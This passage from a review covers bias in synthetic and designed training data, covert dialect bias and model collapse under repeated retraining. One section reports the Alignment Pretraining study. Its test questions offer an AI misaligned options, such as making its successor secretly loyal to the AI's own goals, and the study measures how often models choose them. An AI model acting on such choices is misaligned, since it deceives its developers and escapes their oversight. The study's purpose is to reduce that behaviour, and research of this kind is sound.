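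Consistency training relies on the model behaving well when the cue is absent. If a model recommends men for surgical posts when nobody has expressed an opinion, the training would teach it to recommend men whatever the user thinks. People therefore still have to choose which cues the model should ignore and check that its original answers are worth copying.

### Writing the training corpus

Developers can also generate much of the text that a model is first trained on. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1, a small programming model from Microsoft. Its training data was meant to be of "textbook quality" and combined filtered web pages with text written by GPT-3.5. The paper omits some details of how the developers generated this text for proprietary reasons, so outsiders can't easily tell what the specification was.

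The textbook-like data used to train the successor model, phi-1.5, was meant to teach skills efficiently. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports that it also "appears to have an attenuating effect" on toxic language, compared with training only on web text. The developers gave phi-1.5 86 prompts that invited offensive text, such as the opening of a sentence about why some group is inferior. They graded the responses by hand and recorded 47 passes, 34 failures and 4 cases in which the model did not understand (one prompt is unaccounted for). The paper also contrasts a violent continuation from another model, Falcon-7B, with a dry, textbook-like one from phi-1.5. The evidence is thin because the two models differ in more than their data and phi-1.5 still failed about 40% of the prompts.

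A much better controlled experiment tested whether training text about AI affects how a model behaves. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI that deceives people or seizes power, and a language model might learn to act the same way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. For two versions, about 1% of the training text consisted of generated documents, including news articles, textbook chapters and science fiction. One set showed an AI choosing a harmful action in a high-stakes situation, while the other showed it choosing the responsible action and explained why.

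To test the models, the researchers wrote questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intended. For example, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The generated documents covered situations similar to those in 2,671 of the questions. Another 1,503 questions had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

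| Training data about AI | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 9% resembles the effect of exam coaching, because the documents described similar situations and gave the right choice. The drop from 40% to 6% is more informative, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same format, and choosing the right answer to a written question is much easier than behaving well in a long task.

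Adding good examples worked better than deleting bad ones. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on almost no text about AI in high-stakes situations never learns what the harmful options are or why an AI should reject them. The benefit of adding good examples also persisted after the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. When both models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary web text.

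Adding the documents lowered scores by an average of 2 to 4 percentage points across seven tests of ability, but some losses were larger. Adding them throughout training reduced accuracy from 85% to 74% on a set of easy science questions and from 66% to 55% on questions about everyday physical tasks. Adding them only in the last 1% of training avoided most of these losses and was almost as effective. After assistant training, that model chose the misaligned action in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% when the documents were added throughout. The researchers trained each version only once because of the expense, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

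Six other language models wrote the documents. The specification came from people's writing on AI safety, which Claude Opus 4.5 turned into situations with an aligned and a misaligned choice. The six models therefore wrote many variations on a judgement that people had largely made already.

### Is the bias gone or only hidden?

The main objection is that a lower score may mean a model is still biased but has learned not to show it on the test. Evidence for this comes from models trained with human feedback to avoid offensive answers.

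*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) compares how language models describe African Americans with how they judge people who write in African American English. The dialect prompts never mentioned race. Each contained a short text in either African American English or standardised American English and asked about its writer. The texts came in pairs, one in each dialect, and in some pairs both had the same meaning. When prompts named African Americans, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 associated them only with positive adjectives, but both models associated the dialect only with negative ones.

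To see what human feedback had changed, the researchers compared GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, an earlier model trained without it. They scored the adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from 0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect indicated the group, the average went from −1.15 to −1.03, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The two models may also differ in other ways, but if human feedback had removed the underlying association, the dialect score would probably have risen too.

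The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's words were the only evidence, the models convicted speakers of African American English 68.7% of the time and speakers of standardised English 62.1% of the time. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of African American English speakers and 22.8% of standardised English speakers. Larger models showed less prejudice when the prompt named the group, but more when it contained only the dialect.

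Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, found a similar split with a test adapted from psychology. GPT-4 did very well on standard bias tests. When a question did not contain enough information to answer, for example, it correctly declined to guess 98% of the time. The researchers then gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two group names after each. The score is

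bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1,

where 0 means no association and 1 means a complete one. In one response, GPT-4 gave "girl" seven school subjects, five of them in the arts and humanities, and gave "boy" seven, five of them in science and mathematics. Its score was 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43.

Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes across eight models. Because the task forces a choice, it could pick up associations that never affect ordinary use, so the researchers also asked the models to make decisions about pairs of people. GPT-4 tended to recommend a candidate with a white-sounding name for an executive job and one with a Black-sounding name for a secretarial job.

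The models in both studies are now old, and neither study tested data designed in any of the ways described here, so the objection applies by analogy. It is weakest against Ktena and colleagues' medical classifiers, because the gap in detecting cancer is itself the harm. If a classifier catches melanoma equally often in men and women, that gap has been removed rather than hidden, though the classifier may still fail groups that nobody labelled.

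The toxicity test of phi-1.5 is much more likely to miss covert bias, because its prompts openly invited insults. Hofmann and colleagues found that human feedback can suppress this overt kind of bias without affecting the rest. Counterfactual augmentation has a similar weakness. Swapping "he" and "she" tests and trains a model on explicit signs of gender, but dialect prejudice is triggered by language features that a list of pronouns doesn't include.

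Chua and colleagues ran the broadest test beyond the original target. They measured eight other biases, and seven fell further than in the control. Wei and colleagues moved from sentiment and similar tasks to politics and arithmetic, but still measured sycophancy. Tice and colleagues tested a more distant effect. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of unsafe examples can make it behave badly in general, and they found that the documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent this.

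Even when a model's behaviour improves, the cue may still influence its internal state. Irpan and colleagues compared the internal activations of Gemma 3 4B on prompts with and without a user's suggestion. As consistency training made the answers more alike, the activations moved further apart. This does not prove that a bias remained, since a model may need to recognise a suggestion to ignore it. A second method, which trained the activations themselves to match, reduced sycophancy about equally well.

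Supporters of designed data can reply that developers could target a hidden bias once someone finds a test for it. Hofmann and colleagues note that common datasets for human feedback contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of African American English and standardised English equally. Their experiment paired 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into standardised English. A developer could use pairs like these in consistency training to teach a model to judge both writers the same way. None of these studies tried this, and *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (Lin and Li, 2025) describes research on reducing implicit bias as still limited. The approach also depends on someone discovering the bias first, as Hofmann and colleagues did by examining dialect when most tests looked only at explicit mentions of race.

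## The view that bias settles at a level set by the model

On the fourth view, using designed data only at the start of a training loop has a temporary effect, because repeated generation moves bias towards a level that depends on the model and not on the starting data. If the starting data is less biased than this level, bias grows over the rounds, and if it is more biased, bias shrinks.

Suppose a model rewrites a collection of texts in every round, and each text is either neutral or stereotyped. The model turns a neutral text into a stereotyped one with probability 0.05, and a stereotyped text into a neutral one with probability 0.35. If xₜ is the share of stereotyped texts after t rounds,

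xₜ₊₁ = 0.05 (1 − xₜ) + 0.65 xₜ = 0.05 + 0.6 xₜ.

The share stops changing when equal numbers of texts move in each direction, which happens at 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35), or 12.5%. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to that level.

| Round | Low start | High start |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 9.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 10.9% | 17.8% |
| 3 | 11.5% | 15.7% |

A developer who removed every stereotyped text at the start would have 5% stereotyped texts after one round and 9.8% after three. Halving the probability that the model adds a stereotype would work better in the long run, because bias would then settle at about 6.7%. The level at which bias settles is not necessarily close to the target.

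### Iterated learning

The theory behind this view comes from research on how languages change. In iterated learning, each learner in a chain studies examples the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) worked out what such a chain converges to if the learners follow Bayes' rule.

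Each learner starts with the same prior, P(h), which is the probability it gives to a hypothesis h before seeing any data. In their case a hypothesis is a language. After seeing data d, the learner has a posterior probability for each hypothesis,

P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / P(d).

Each learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to the probabilities it assigns after seeing its data, and uses that hypothesis to generate data for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the probability of a learner holding a given hypothesis converges to the prior probability of that hypothesis, whatever data the first learner saw.

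To see why the chain stays at the prior once it gets there, suppose that one learner's hypothesis follows the prior. Its data then has the distribution P(d), and averaging the next learner's posterior over that data gives

Σ P(h | d) P(d) = Σ P(d | h) P(h) = P(h),

where the sums run over all possible data. The prior reproduces itself. Other distributions move towards it because the original data enters the chain only once, while the prior affects every learner. The amount of data each learner sees does not change the end point. The exception is a chain in which the data always identifies the teacher's hypothesis with certainty, because every learner then copies the first one forever.

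Griffiths and Kalish use "prior" for everything that makes a hypothesis easier to learn, including knowledge from other data, not just innate beliefs. For a language model, that would include what it learned from text before the loop began. A level of bias "set by the model" may therefore come largely from human bias in that text.

### Learners that choose the likeliest hypothesis

The result changes if learners always choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. Griffiths and Kalish illustrate this with two languages. Suppose every learner gives language A a prior probability of 60% and sees one example. Half of all examples fit both languages equally well. The others point to the teacher's language, except for 5% that are errors.

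If learners pick a language at random in proportion to its posterior probability, A's share settles at 60%. If they choose the most likely language, they pick A every time the example is uninformative. A learner whose teacher used B then switches to A with probability 0.525, while one whose teacher used A switches to B with probability only 0.025. A's share settles at 0.525 / 0.55, or about 95%. Any prior between 50% and 95% in favour of A gives the same figure.

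The chain's outcome still doesn't depend on its starting point, but it now exaggerates the learners' bias. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* makes the same point about human languages, where weak learning biases may be enough to produce rules with almost no exceptions. The outcome for language models therefore depends largely on whether they behave more like learners that sample or learners that maximise, which *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) examines. Sharpening would probably push a loop towards maximising.

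The theory also assumes that learners are alike. According to the entry on iterated learning in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, it is an open question what happens when their biases differ, as they would on a web of text from many models and people. Convergence can also fail if the training sets keep growing. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, showed that slightly and steadily lengthening the training sessions is enough to keep later learners from being taught only what they already knew.

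### Chains of language models

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) ran such chains with GPT-4, without retraining it. In one task, they told the model how many of 10 coin flips had come up heads and asked it to predict how many of the next 100 would. A program then simulated 10 flips of a coin with the predicted rate of heads, and the cycle began again. The chains started from coins that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time. After 12 steps, most predictions were close to 0% or 100% heads, a pattern that also appears in experiments with people.

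The distribution across many chains can be stable and independent of the starting point even when nearly every individual chain is at an extreme. A single loop that becomes completely skewed therefore does not refute the fixed-level view.

In *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution*, Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024) assume that language models choose the most likely hypothesis. They prove that, under this and other idealised conditions, a long enough chain concentrates on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. This claim is stronger than the one Griffiths and Kalish make for such learners, since language B never disappears in the two-language example. The bias that grows is the model's own preference, which may differ from the skew in the data.

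Ren and colleagues ran an experiment that helps distinguish a loop that settles at a level set by the model from one that amplifies the majority in its data. A model invented acronyms, using its previous output as examples. Language models tend to favour common words, so the researchers varied how many of the first 20 acronyms were common words. When that share started at 20%, 30%, 40% or 50%, it ended above 90%. When it started at 10%, it reached only 44%, with wide variation between runs. A loop that amplified the majority in its data would have made common words rarer in most of these cases. However, every run started at or below 50%, so the experiment could not show whether a high share would fall.

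The level at which the bias settled also changed when Ren and colleagues restricted which examples they passed to the model. When they passed on only acronyms that were not common words, common words made up 22% to 50% of the final output. In a loop with a checker, the level may therefore depend on what the checker accepts as well as on the model.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied retelling. A model received a text written by a person and passed its own version to another copy of itself, for 50 steps. The researchers used six models, 20 starting texts and three instructions: rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. For properties such as toxicity and length, they fitted a straight line,

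final value = I + s × initial value.

If s is between −1 and 1, applying this line repeatedly leads to I / (1 − s), which they call the position of an attractor. Its strength is 1 − s. In one round of the rewriting example, I = 0.05 and s = 0.6, so the position is 12.5% and the strength is 0.4.

Toxicity fell quickly to almost zero and had a stronger attractor than the other properties. Attractors were weakest when the model had to rephrase the text and strongest when it was free to continue it. Their positions varied between models. For example, GPT-3.5's texts became shorter on average, while GPT-4o-mini's became longer. Fine-tuning a model to follow instructions also shifted some of the positions, which suggests that developers can change the level at which a bias settles.

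Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property. Their method yields one whenever the slope of the fitted line is below 1, and measurement noise can also lower the slope, which weakens this evidence. With two of the Llama 3 models, the scores for positive sentiment formed two separate clusters, so the single fitted position may describe few of the actual texts. The researchers did compare predictions from the first 10 steps with the results after 50 and judged by eye that they agreed.

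### Gender bias in Gemma's output

*Equilibrium Dynamics and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Synthetically Generated Data* provides the most direct evidence on social bias. Kattamuri, Vats and colleagues tested Google's Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model with about 2 billion parameters. They wrote sets of 50 prompts, such as a request to describe a nurse's responsibilities, with three levels of gender bias. In each of three rounds, Gemma generated five new prompts from every prompt in the previous round, so each set of 50 led to 6,250 prompts in the final round.

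The researchers measured bias in two ways. The embedding measure turns each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It counts the prompt as biased if those numbers are much closer to the average for starting prompts about male-associated jobs than to the average for those about female-associated jobs, or the reverse. The rule-based measure counts stereotypical pairings of pronouns and jobs, such as "she" with "nurse", as a share of the prompts that mention gender.

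| Starting bias | Measure | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Embedding | 8.0% | 11.2% | 12.0% | 10.9% | +36% |
| Medium | Embedding | 18.0% | 14.4% | 13.8% | 13.4% | −26% |
| High | Embedding | 27.3% | 24.1% | 22.6% | 20.3% | −26% |
| Low | Rule-based | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% | 34.2% | +71% |
| Medium | Rule-based | 46.7% | 56.0% | 55.7% | 57.9% | +24% |
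| High | Rule-based | 54.2% | 54.5% | 54.2% | 53.5% | −1% |

On the embedding measure, bias rose in the run that started low and fell in the other two, as the fixed-level view predicts. Kattamuri and colleagues estimate Gemma's own level at about 11% to 13%, which the run that started high had not reached. If that run's distance to 12% kept shrinking at the average rate of the first three rounds, it would need about ten more rounds to get down to 13%.

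The size of the rise from the low start depends heavily on single prompts. In a set of 50 prompts, 8% is only four. With one more biased prompt, the starting figure would have been 10% and the increase 9% instead of 36%.

The embedding measure may also track topics more than stereotypes. A prompt about nursing can count as biased just because it resembles the starting prompts about nurses. If Gemma's later prompts moved away from the original jobs, the score could fall without any change in how the model portrays men and women. The rule-based measure is closer to the ordinary meaning of a stereotype, and it rose by 24% from the medium start, where the embedding measure fell by 26%. The rule-based scores move closer together over the rounds, so they may also settle at a fixed level, but it would be above 50%.

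Kattamuri and colleagues then tried to reduce the bias by adding gender-swapped versions of the prompts, such as "male nurse" for "nurse". To measure the effect, they trained a simple classifier to predict a prompt's gender association from its embedding. Their "downstream score" measures the difference between the probabilities the classifier assigned to "male" and "female".

| Starting bias | Unmodified loop | With gender-swapped prompts | Reduction |
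|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.424 | 0.005 | 98.8% |
| Medium | 0.140 | 0.009 | 93.6% |
| High | 0.057 | 0.039 | 31.6% |
| Average | 0.207 | 0.018 | 91.3% |

The 91% figure compares the two average scores. The average of the three reductions is about 75%, and the smallest reduction came where the starting bias was highest. The score is also hard to interpret, because in the unmodified loop it was highest for the least biased starting set. A control that instead added neutral prompts had an average score of 0.219, so a larger dataset does not explain the improvement. But the test measured a classifier's predictions about the prompts, and did not train a language model on them to see how it would behave.

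Gender-swapped prompts also produced the highest embedding bias of the four strategies tested, though none of the differences from the unmodified loop was statistically significant. The researchers attribute the conflict to the swaps, which create two distinct but balanced groups of prompts. They tested for significance only between strategies, so it is unclear whether the rises and falls within the unmodified loop are due to chance.

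A more basic limitation is that Gemma's parameters never changed. A fixed model that processes its own output has the same tendencies in every round, so convergence to a level is unsurprising. Retraining can change those tendencies. The theory assumes identical learners, which may be approximately true if each round starts from the same base model. If each round instead continues training the previous model, the prior changes too, and the level may change as a result.

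### Telling the two views apart

Both views predict that a bias will grow if it starts below the model's own level. Proskurina and her co-authors found wider gaps after retraining on generated biographies, but all their loops had the same starting point, so the results do not show which view is right.

The views differ on what happens from other starting points. If a loop amplifies whatever skew is in its data, then at a temperature of 0.7, for example, a 70% share of women grows and a 30% share shrinks. If the model sets the level, both shares move towards the same value, and a share above that value falls even when it is the majority. The end point should then depend on the model, not on the starting data.

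A decisive experiment would start by training copies of one base model on at least three datasets that differ only in their skew, with one below the level where the model's bias is suspected to settle and one well above it. Researchers would then retrain each copy on its own output for ten or more rounds, adding no real data. They would run this several times, check that accuracy held up, and repeat the experiment with a second model whose bias settles at a different level.

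Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) came close to this design in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, but they studied a property of language instead of a social bias. They retrained the same base version of LLaMA-2-7B for ten rounds, starting from either ordinary text or artificially regular text, and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The scores started at 0.41 and 0.52 and ended at 0.31 and 0.33, so the gap between them almost closed. But both ended below both starting points, which general deterioration could also explain. With ordinary text, the score first rose to 0.47 and was still falling between rounds seven and ten, so it had not clearly settled.

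Kovač and colleagues' experiment with senators' tweets comes closer to testing this view in its choice of bias and starting points. Output from both political extremes became more moderate, which simple amplification of the data's skew would not produce. However, the researchers added new human tweets in every round, which would have held each loop near its starting lean, and they used a mixture of models, which hides any level specific to one model. Running the same five collections with a single model and no new human tweets would show whether the loops settle at the same lean.

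## How much real data is needed and what it corrects

Many researchers think the main protection against model collapse is real data, such as the human tweets that Kovač and colleagues added in every round, but they disagree about how much a training loop needs. Real data may not also reduce an inherited bias, because the bias usually came from real data.

### Replace, accumulate or mix

Most theory of collapse assumes that developers replace all the training data in every round. They can instead accumulate data, keeping all the original real data and adding each model's output to it. If the batches are equal in size, the real share falls to a half, a third, a quarter and so on. A third option is a fixed-budget mix, in which every round uses the same number of examples and a set share of them is real.

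In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued that accumulation is closer to what happens on the web, where new text joins old text. They also proved that accumulation limits the error in linear regression, where a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. The real labels are generated from the true weights, w\*, plus random noise. In each later round, the current model labels the same inputs, and fresh noise is added to its labels.

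Let eₙ be the change in the fitted weights that the noise in round n would cause if the model trained on that round's data alone. The first model has weights w₁ = w\* + e₁. A model trained only on its output would have weights w₁ + e₂, and pooling that output with the equally large first dataset gives the average of the two, w₁ + e₂/2. In general,

wₙ = [(n − 1) wₙ₋₁ + (wₙ₋₁ + eₙ)] / n = wₙ₋₁ + eₙ/n.

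The noise in different rounds is independent and averages zero, so the expected squared errors add up. If the first model's error is E, the error of the nth is

E (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times E. Under replacement, nothing divides the new noise by n, and the error grows to nE. The table compares the regimes, giving each error as a multiple of the first model's. The figures for the fixed budget are approximate and come from a similar calculation with fresh real data in every round.

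| Training data | 10th model | 100th model | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace | 10 | 100 | None |
| Replace, with more generated data each round | 2.9 | 5.2 | None |
| Fixed budget, 10% real | 4.6 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Fixed budget, 50% real | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Accumulate | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Accumulating data caps the error but does not reduce it. The hundredth model has 100 times as much data as the first but is still less accurate. In *Learning from Synthetic Data*, Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026) derived the same factor of π²/6 for estimating an average, and pointed out that a learner who receives no new real data would do better to ignore the generated data.

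Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested accumulation on neural networks. They trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written these stories, so the "real" data was also synthetic, but it came from outside the loop. The error on unseen stories rose when each model's output replaced the previous data. It stayed level or fell when the data accumulated, even when the models generated stories at a temperature of 0.3. With accumulated data, the error of a model that generates the shapes of molecules stayed roughly constant over eight rounds.

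The results for faces were less reassuring because the error still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but they seemed to lose details such as glasses and accessories. The average error can therefore remain tolerable while rarer features disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which a different type of model, trained on a much smaller dataset, deteriorated rapidly under accumulation.

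### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion, also from linear regression. They trained a model once on a mixture in which a share p of the examples was generated, with labels that followed slightly wrong weights. For large datasets, the error is about

σ²d/n + p²c²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, d the number of inputs and n the number of examples. The last quantity, c², is the average squared difference between the labels that the real and generated sources would give to the same input. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error has a floor.

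If σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, the first term is 0.01 with 10,000 examples. If 10% of the data is generated, the floor is also 0.01, so more data can at most halve the error. If only 1% is generated, the floor is 0.0001, which matters little until the dataset reaches about a million examples. Dohmatob and colleagues warn that even 1% of generated data can lead to collapse. This is true as they define collapse, since larger datasets eventually stop helping, but the damage may be very small.

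Giving the generated examples less weight does not solve the problem. Dohmatob and colleagues found that, as the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero, which amounts to throwing them away. In experiments with handwritten digits, more data helped less as the generated share rose, and improvement eventually levelled off. With GPT-2 and children's stories, moderate amounts of generated text slowed improvement. The researchers expect a plateau there too, but did not observe one.

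The two theories are compatible because they make different assumptions about why generated data is wrong. In the accumulation proof, the errors are random noise that averages out to zero. Dohmatob and her co-authors assume a fixed mismatch that persists however much data the model generates. A stereotype or a preference for common outputs is more like a fixed mismatch, so the accumulation bound offers little assurance about inherited bias.

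Papers also define "collapse" differently, which adds to the confusion. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, a loss of rare cases, and a change in how much additional data helps. A model with a stable error floor has not collapsed by the definition Gerstgrasser and colleagues used, but it has by Dohmatob and colleagues' definition.

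Researchers have disagreed over how to interpret a single graph. It comes from one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments with generated faces, and shows a measure of error doubling by the fifth round and then levelling off. Alemohammad and colleagues counted the doubling as collapse, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the levelling off as evidence that accumulation avoids collapse. Schaeffer worked on both the accumulation paper and the review of definitions, so the review is not neutral, but the distinction it draws is sound.

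Schaeffer and colleagues consider a catastrophic rise in error unlikely because developers do not delete their real data. They still expect models to lose some rare cases, with much of the harm often falling on particular subgroups, but say nobody knows how many cases will be lost or how quickly. This loss matters more for bias than the average error does.

### When nobody can tell which data is real

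New text from the web is a mixture of real and generated material, usually without labels to separate them. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied accumulation under this condition. Their model estimates the mean and spread of a bell curve from all the data collected so far. Let rₜ be the real share of the batch added in round t, and sₜ that batch's share of the whole dataset. The estimates converge to the truth exactly when the sum

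r₁s₁ + r₂s₂ + r₃s₃ + …

grows without limit.

If the batches are equal in size, sₜ is roughly 1/t, and any constant share of real data is enough, however small. The share can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough. A share of 1/ln t is enough, but 1/√t is not. In practice, 1/ln t still requires a lot of real data. After 10,000 rounds it is about 11%, while 1/√t is 1%.

Convergence may also be too slow to be useful. If less than half of each batch is generated, halving the expected squared error takes about twice the current amount of data, the same as with real data alone. If 90% is generated, it takes 32 times the current amount, and at 99%, about 10¹⁵ times. Finding and removing generated examples would help most when they are a large majority. In a simulation with a million examples, 90% to 95% of them generated, perfect detection would have cut the squared error about a thousandfold.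 Judging by Pew's estimate, the generated share of the real web may still be below half.

Turgeman and Tirer also retrained an image generator on small photographs. Its images became better than the first model's whenever the new batches included some real photographs, and they improved faster with more of them. But when most of the new images were generated rather than real, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory does not predict.

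Amin and colleagues found the same turning point at one half, and showed that crossing it can be worse for a classifier. Ordinary training selects the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on its data. Suppose the original data contains no male nurses, and the first model labels every male nurse as a physician. If later batches include male nurses but the model supplies 60% of the labels, most of those nurses are mislabeled, so the rule with the fewest mistakes repeats the error. If the model supplies only 40%, most of the labels are correct and the next model can learn from them.

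Amin and colleagues proved that when more than half of the training data is generated, ordinary training can permanently stop reducing its error, even on a very simple task. They also proved that, with unlimited computation, other algorithms that can consult earlier models as well as the data can learn the correct rule for any generated share below 100%. In their setting, real labels are always correct, so any label that differs from what the model supplying labels at the time would have given must be real. Human labels are rarely that reliable, and a person who shares the model's stereotype would give the same label as the model.

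### One real example per round

The most optimistic recent claim is that a single data point from the outside world could be enough to prevent collapse. It appeared in May in King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026). In June, *Comment empêcher l'effondrement des IA ?* (2026), an article on the French site Techno-Science, made a similar claim about one human example among a large amount of artificial data.

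The study behind these reports, the preprint *Lost in Retraining* (Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi, 2025), is narrower. It deals with exponential families, a class of fairly simple statistical models that includes the coin flip. It also adds one new real example to the generated data in every round, rather than only once.

Jangjoo and colleagues worked out where such a loop ends up. If m real examples enter each round, the long-run probability of finding the model with parameters θ is proportional to

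e^(−2m D(q, θ)),

where D measures how far the model is from the real distribution, q. For a trait that 70% of people have, this formula implies that the model's share averages 70% but keeps moving, with a variance of 0.21/(2m + 1). The number of generated examples does not affect the result, as long as it is much larger than m.

With one real example per round, the standard deviation is about 26 percentage points. The share is above 95% about a fifth of the time and below 50% about a quarter of the time. The loop never gets permanently stuck, but the model may be badly wrong at any moment. With 10 real examples, the standard deviation falls to 10 points, and with 100 it is about 3.

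Jangjoo and colleagues say that the effect of outside data depends on the model's details, and that large neural networks operate under very different conditions. King's College London reports that the team found similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a type of neural network, and hopes to test larger networks.

They also found that a loop without outside data can sometimes avoid collapse through regularisation, which pushes a model's parameters towards certain values, usually small ones. They suggest that the loop then brings out the biases built into the algorithm or architecture instead of amplifying those in the starting data. This gives some support to the view that the model itself sets the level of bias.

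### What real data does to a skew

In all these theories, success means recovering the distribution that the real data came from. If that distribution is skewed, a fully successful model accurately reproduces the skew.

Suppose that women are 70% of the nurses in the real data, and that a share r of each round's training data is real. The rest comes from the previous model at a temperature of 0.7. If S(x) is the share that this temperature produces from a share x, then

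xₜ₊₁ = 0.7r + (1 − r) S(xₜ).

The table shows where the loop settles if it starts at 70%, with enough data to make drift negligible.

| Real share of training data | Women in training data | Women in generated text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 96% | 99% |
| 25% | 89% | 95% |
| 50% | 78% | 86% |
| 75% | 72% | 80% |
| 100% | 70% | 77% |

Adding real data limits the amplification, but most of it remains when only a tenth of the training data is real. No mixture brings the share of texts about women below 70%, because 70% of the real examples are about women and sharpening never shrinks a majority. Even a model trained entirely on real data writes about women 77% of the time at this temperature, so a developer would also have to change how the model generates text to lower the share further.

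More real data brings the training set closer to a workforce that is 70% women, but even the best mixture is still 20 percentage points from an equal split.

Accumulation does not prevent this kind of amplification either. When the dataset contains one real batch and nine generated batches of the same size, women make up about 85% of the nurses, compared with practically 100% under replacement. With accumulation, the share keeps rising towards 100% because each new batch is more skewed than the data before it.

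### Real data that could correct a bias

New real data can correct a skew only if it differs from the old data, for example by including more underrepresented people. Suppose the developer recruits equal numbers of male and female nurses and uses their biographies as the real part of each round. The share of women falls from 70% towards 50% if these biographies make up half of the training data, but rises to about 93% if they make up only a tenth, because sharpening then outweighs the balanced data.

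Near an equal split, sampling at temperature T multiplies a small imbalance by 1/T, and replacing a fraction r of the training data with real, balanced data multiplies it by 1 − r. The imbalance shrinks only if (1 − r)/T is below 1, so r must be greater than 1 − T. At a temperature of 0.7, more than 30% of the training data has to be real and balanced. With plain sampling (T = 1), any amount of such data would eventually remove the imbalance.

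Keeping the original data does not help a group that is entirely missing from it, such as nonbinary people in *Bias in Bios*. A new random sample might include them, but it can easily miss a very small group, so it makes more sense to look for them deliberately.

Measured outcomes can also correct biased judgements in the original labels. Suppose a bank's loan officers often turned down people from one group who would have repaid. A model trained on more of the officers' decisions would learn the same mistake more precisely, whereas records of who repaid could reveal it. But the bank only finds out whether people repay if it lends to them. To learn whether it rejects the wrong applicants, it would have to lend to some it would normally refuse. Similarly, a biopsy can show that a doctor missed a disease, but only in patients who were biopsied.

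### Does the number or the share matter?

It is still unclear whether a developer should aim for a certain number of real examples or a certain share. If random drift is the main problem, Jangjoo and colleagues' formula suggests that the number matters, but if sharpening is the main problem, the share matters. The table shows the predicted results of drift and of sharpening for a 70% majority, with fresh real data in every round.

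| Real examples per round | All examples per round | Typical deviation from 70% with drift alone | Majority in training data at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10,000 | About 1 point | 96% |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | About 1 point | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | About 0.3 points | 96% |

Researchers could test these predictions by retraining copies of one base model several times on each mixture, with both plain sampling and a temperature of 0.7. Ten rounds should be enough to show the effect of sharpening. Drift would take longer, up to a few hundred rounds when only 1% of the data is real, so studying it with smaller datasets would take less compute. Zhang and colleagues' single-round forecasts for different real-data shares and noise levels could help researchers choose which mixtures to run in full.

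The experiment would need two more comparisons. Training a model only on the real examples would show whether the generated data was worth adding. Repeating the loops with balanced real data, at shares above and below 30%, would show whether the tipping point exists in a real language model.

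## Whether a student model can outgrow its teacher's errors

In self-training, there may be little real data to contradict the teacher's labels. A student can still become more accurate than its teacher, depending on how the teacher's errors are distributed.

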